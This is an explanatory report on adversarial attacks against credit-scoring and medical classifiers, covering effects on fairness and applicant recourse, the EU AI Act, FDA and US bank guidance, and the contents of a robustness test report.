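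In *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues (2026) studied robustness and fairness together, using the records of 1,084 people in a Parkinson's disease research project. They adjusted the data to reduce bias by age, sex and race, then trained a random forest and a decision tree. Under attack, the models' accuracy fell by 10% to 20% and the gaps between groups widened. One of their measures is the difference between groups in the share of real cases that the model detects. For example, if it detects 90% of men with the disease and 80% of women with it, the difference is 10 points.

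Muhammad and colleagues used data poisoning and what they call label leakage, not changes to a patient's record at the moment of decision, and neither of their models is a neural network. Their results suggest that an attack can harm some groups more than others, but they don't show that robust training has the same effect.

The main results of *TabularBench* and *FraudBench* cover whole test sets, so they don't show whether a defence affects groups unequally for loans or patient records either. A bank or hospital can test for this by measuring each group's results before and after adding the defence, with and without an attack. Each group must have enough people, because in a group of only 20 patients, one changed answer moves accuracy by 5 percentage points.

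### Advice for refused applicants

A refused applicant may ask what to change in order to get the loan. Researchers call such a change recourse. A program can look for it by finding the altered record x′ that minimises

(score of x′ − score needed)² + λ × distance between x and x′

The first term is zero once the altered record reaches the score needed for approval, and the second keeps the change small. Sun and colleagues' attack on patient records has nearly the same form: it adds a gap between scores to a weighted distance. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) compared several methods for finding counterfactual explanations with several for finding adversarial examples. They identified conditions under which the two searches give the same answer, and derived limits on how far apart the answers can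 otherwise be.

In the simple risk score used earlier, 0.5 × loan amount + 0.1 × a credit bureau field, consider an applicant who is 0.04 above the limit and can change only the loan amount. Both searches return the same change, a reduction of 0.08 in the rescaled loan amount. If loans run from 0 to 40,000 dollars, this is a reduction of 3,200 dollars. If a defence cuts the weight on the loan amount from 0.5 to 0.1, the applicant has to ask for 16,000 dollars less to lower the score by the same amount. The defence makes the score harder to manipulate, but an honest applicant who is willing to borrow less also has to reduce the request by five times as much.

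Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, found this pattern in trained models. When a model was adversarially robust, people had to make larger changes to reverse an unfavourable decision, and the suggested changes were less likely to work. A certificate that covers a refusal proves that no change within the perturbation budget, honest or dishonest, will get the applicant a loan.

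A lender can reduce the conflict by treating fields differently. It can make the model insensitive to the hour of the appointment, which has nothing to do with repayment, and keep it sensitive to debts that the credit bureau confirms. It can ask for proof of stated income instead of making the model less sensitive to it. This takes more work than training against every change within a fixed distance, because someone has to judge each field.

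US law also requires lenders to tell applicants the main reasons they were refused. A reason such as "debt too high for your income" helps honest applicants, but dishonest ones can use it to work out which numbers to falsify. Since the lender can't withhold the reason, it has to check those numbers when the same person applies again.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) names adversarial examples, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets new dates for it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. US bank supervisors rely on the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which they issued jointly in April 2026. None of these documents sets a minimum robust accuracy:

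| Document | Binding? | Who it covers | Test or pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | An "appropriate level" of robustness |
| FDA draft on AI devices | No | Companies that want to sell such devices in the US | At least two kinds of security test, no pass mark |
| Section 524B of the US device law | Yes | Makers of "cyber devices", mainly those that can connect to the internet | "Reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity |
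| US guidance on model risk | No | Mainly banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets | None for adversarial inputs |
| NIST's taxonomy | No | Anyone who chooses to use it | None |

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. A large company that breaches it can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A bank that builds its own credit model is the provider. A hospital that buys a device is not the provider, but it must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the device performs.

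The AI Act classes systems that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Card-fraud detectors therefore fall outside Article 15, even though card thieves have more reason than most borrowers to fool a classifier. The EU's general rules on banks' computer security still apply to these detectors. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software.

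The European Union has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Work on the standards continues, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Until they exist, a provider has no agreed way to show that its system's level of robustness is appropriate.

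A private lender's credit model already in service on 2 December 2027 stays exempt until its design changes significantly. It isn't clear whether adding adversarial training counts as such a change. If it does, a lender would have a reason to keep an older, less robust model.

Lenders will also assess their own credit models, because only biometric systems on the same list currently need an outside assessor. Medical devices get an outside assessment, but Article 15 may not fully apply to them. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements there.

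### US medical devices

The FDA lists "model evasion" among the threats to AI devices and describes it as altering inputs so that a model misclassifies them. It wants manufacturers to explain how their security testing addresses the risks to the model. At a minimum, this testing should include fuzz testing and penetration testing.

Fuzz testing and penetration testing do not necessarily involve adversarial examples. Fuzz testing feeds a program malformed input, such as a damaged image file, to see whether it crashes. An adversarial X-ray is a valid file, so a device could pass the fuzz test and still misread the X-ray. In penetration testing, experts try to break into the system, but they may not try to fool the classifier unless asked.

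The FDA also recommends checking how a model performs when its input changes in foreseeable ways, and reporting results by sex, age, race, disease severity, clinical site and equipment. These recommendations concern ordinary performance, so a manufacturer could follow them without reporting how well the model performs for each group under attack.

The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* lists the final version of the AI guidance among the documents to be published "as resources permit". Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, still described the guidance as a draft after February 2026.

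Section 524B requires makers of the devices it covers to have a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale, processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and a list of software components. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how to meet these requirements, but its recommendations are not binding.

Manufacturers may face more scrutiny than these documents suggest. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, reports a dramatic increase in the FDA's security questions about AI, even for devices whose only connection is a USB port. Its examples concern data control, poisoning and access to personal data, so it's unclear how often the agency asks about evasion.

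### US banks

The April 2026 guidance covers statistical models and AI, except generative and agentic AI, so it applies to the classifiers that score loans and payments. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance replaces guidance from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, also withdraws a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

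Comparing a model's predictions with what later happened, one recommended check, is a poor way to find adversarial examples because a disguised fraud looks like any other missed fraud. A more useful recommendation, from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies, is to have objective experts challenge each model, with enough independence and authority to get it changed. A bank could ask those experts to attack the model with full knowledge of its defences.

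The definition of a model excludes fixed rules, so a program that checks the instalment formula is not a model, although the classifier behind it is. A bank that tested only the classifier would miss faults in the check, such as a rounding tolerance wide enough for an attacker to exploit.

Many banks buy their models from vendors. The agencies expect banks to validate these models too, but acknowledge that a vendor may not share the code or data. The bank can still run a black-box attack, but it would have to negotiate access or hire a tester the vendor accepts to run a white-box one.

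### Why a single pass mark would not work

If a regulator defined "appropriate" as a number, such as 70% robust accuracy, it would also need to fix the attack, the perturbation budget, the mutable features and the share of applicants that the model may flag. Otherwise, a lender could reach that figure by refusing nearly everyone, as some networks in *TabularBench* show, or by choosing a tiny budget or treating most fields as immutable.

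Even then, a lender that uses a neural network could show only that certain attacks had failed, because no existing certificate covers such a network with a full set of domain constraints. Published results for a defence can't replace a test on the lender's own data. Zeng and colleagues note in their survey of AI in finance that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks, not under real operating conditions.

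### What a test report should contain

A regulator or buyer can more usefully ask for a full account of the test. Here is what an invented lender's report might contain, for 1,000 applicants of whom 200 would default:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A bad borrower who wants approval, has similar loan data and can apply three times; also a white-box attacker as the worst case |
| Mutable features | Loan amount, term, purpose, stated income and job title; nobody checks income |
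| Constraints | The instalment formula to the nearest cent, and open accounts no higher than total accounts; a second run adds 40 mined rules, which 2% of real records break |
| Budget | Loan amount down by up to 20%, income up by up to 15%, any term or purpose |
| Attack | CAA, with results after 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 generations |
| Adaptive testing | Two outside experts had four weeks and full knowledge of the defence |
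| Result | The model flags 142 bad loans with no attack and 122 under the strongest one |
| False alarms | The model refuses 340 good borrowers, up from 310 before the defence |
| Groups | Refusals of good borrowers rose from 41% to 47% for those under 30 and from 38% to 41% for the rest |
| Recourse | The median refused applicant has to ask for 4,000 dollars less, up from 2,500 |

The results at several search lengths show whether the attack was still finding new cases when it stopped. If the model flags 130 bad loans after 500 generations and 122 after 1,000, a longer run would probably lower the figure again. The second run shows whether the model's apparent robustness depends on mined rules. The false alarms show whether the defence works by refusing more people.

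The adaptive test is the hardest item to judge, because a failed attack may only mean that the testers weren't skilled enough. The report should list what they tried. It helps if they also attacked a weakened version of the model. If they couldn't break that one either, their failure against the real model is little evidence that it is robust.

In place of the constraints, a hospital should state the image format, the scanner, whether a clinician reviews the image, and whether the tester saved and reloaded each altered scan before running the model. It should also ask whether the manufacturer measured clean accuracy and robust accuracy with the same settings. Han and colleagues' X-ray network, for instance, uses different settings for each.

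A report describes one version of a model, and retraining on new data can change which fields the model relies on. A bank that retrains every month could run the fast gradient attack each time and save the full test for larger changes to the model. It should give the complete report to its supervisor and auditors but not publish it, because a list of the input changes that fooled the model would spare a real attacker most of the work of finding them.
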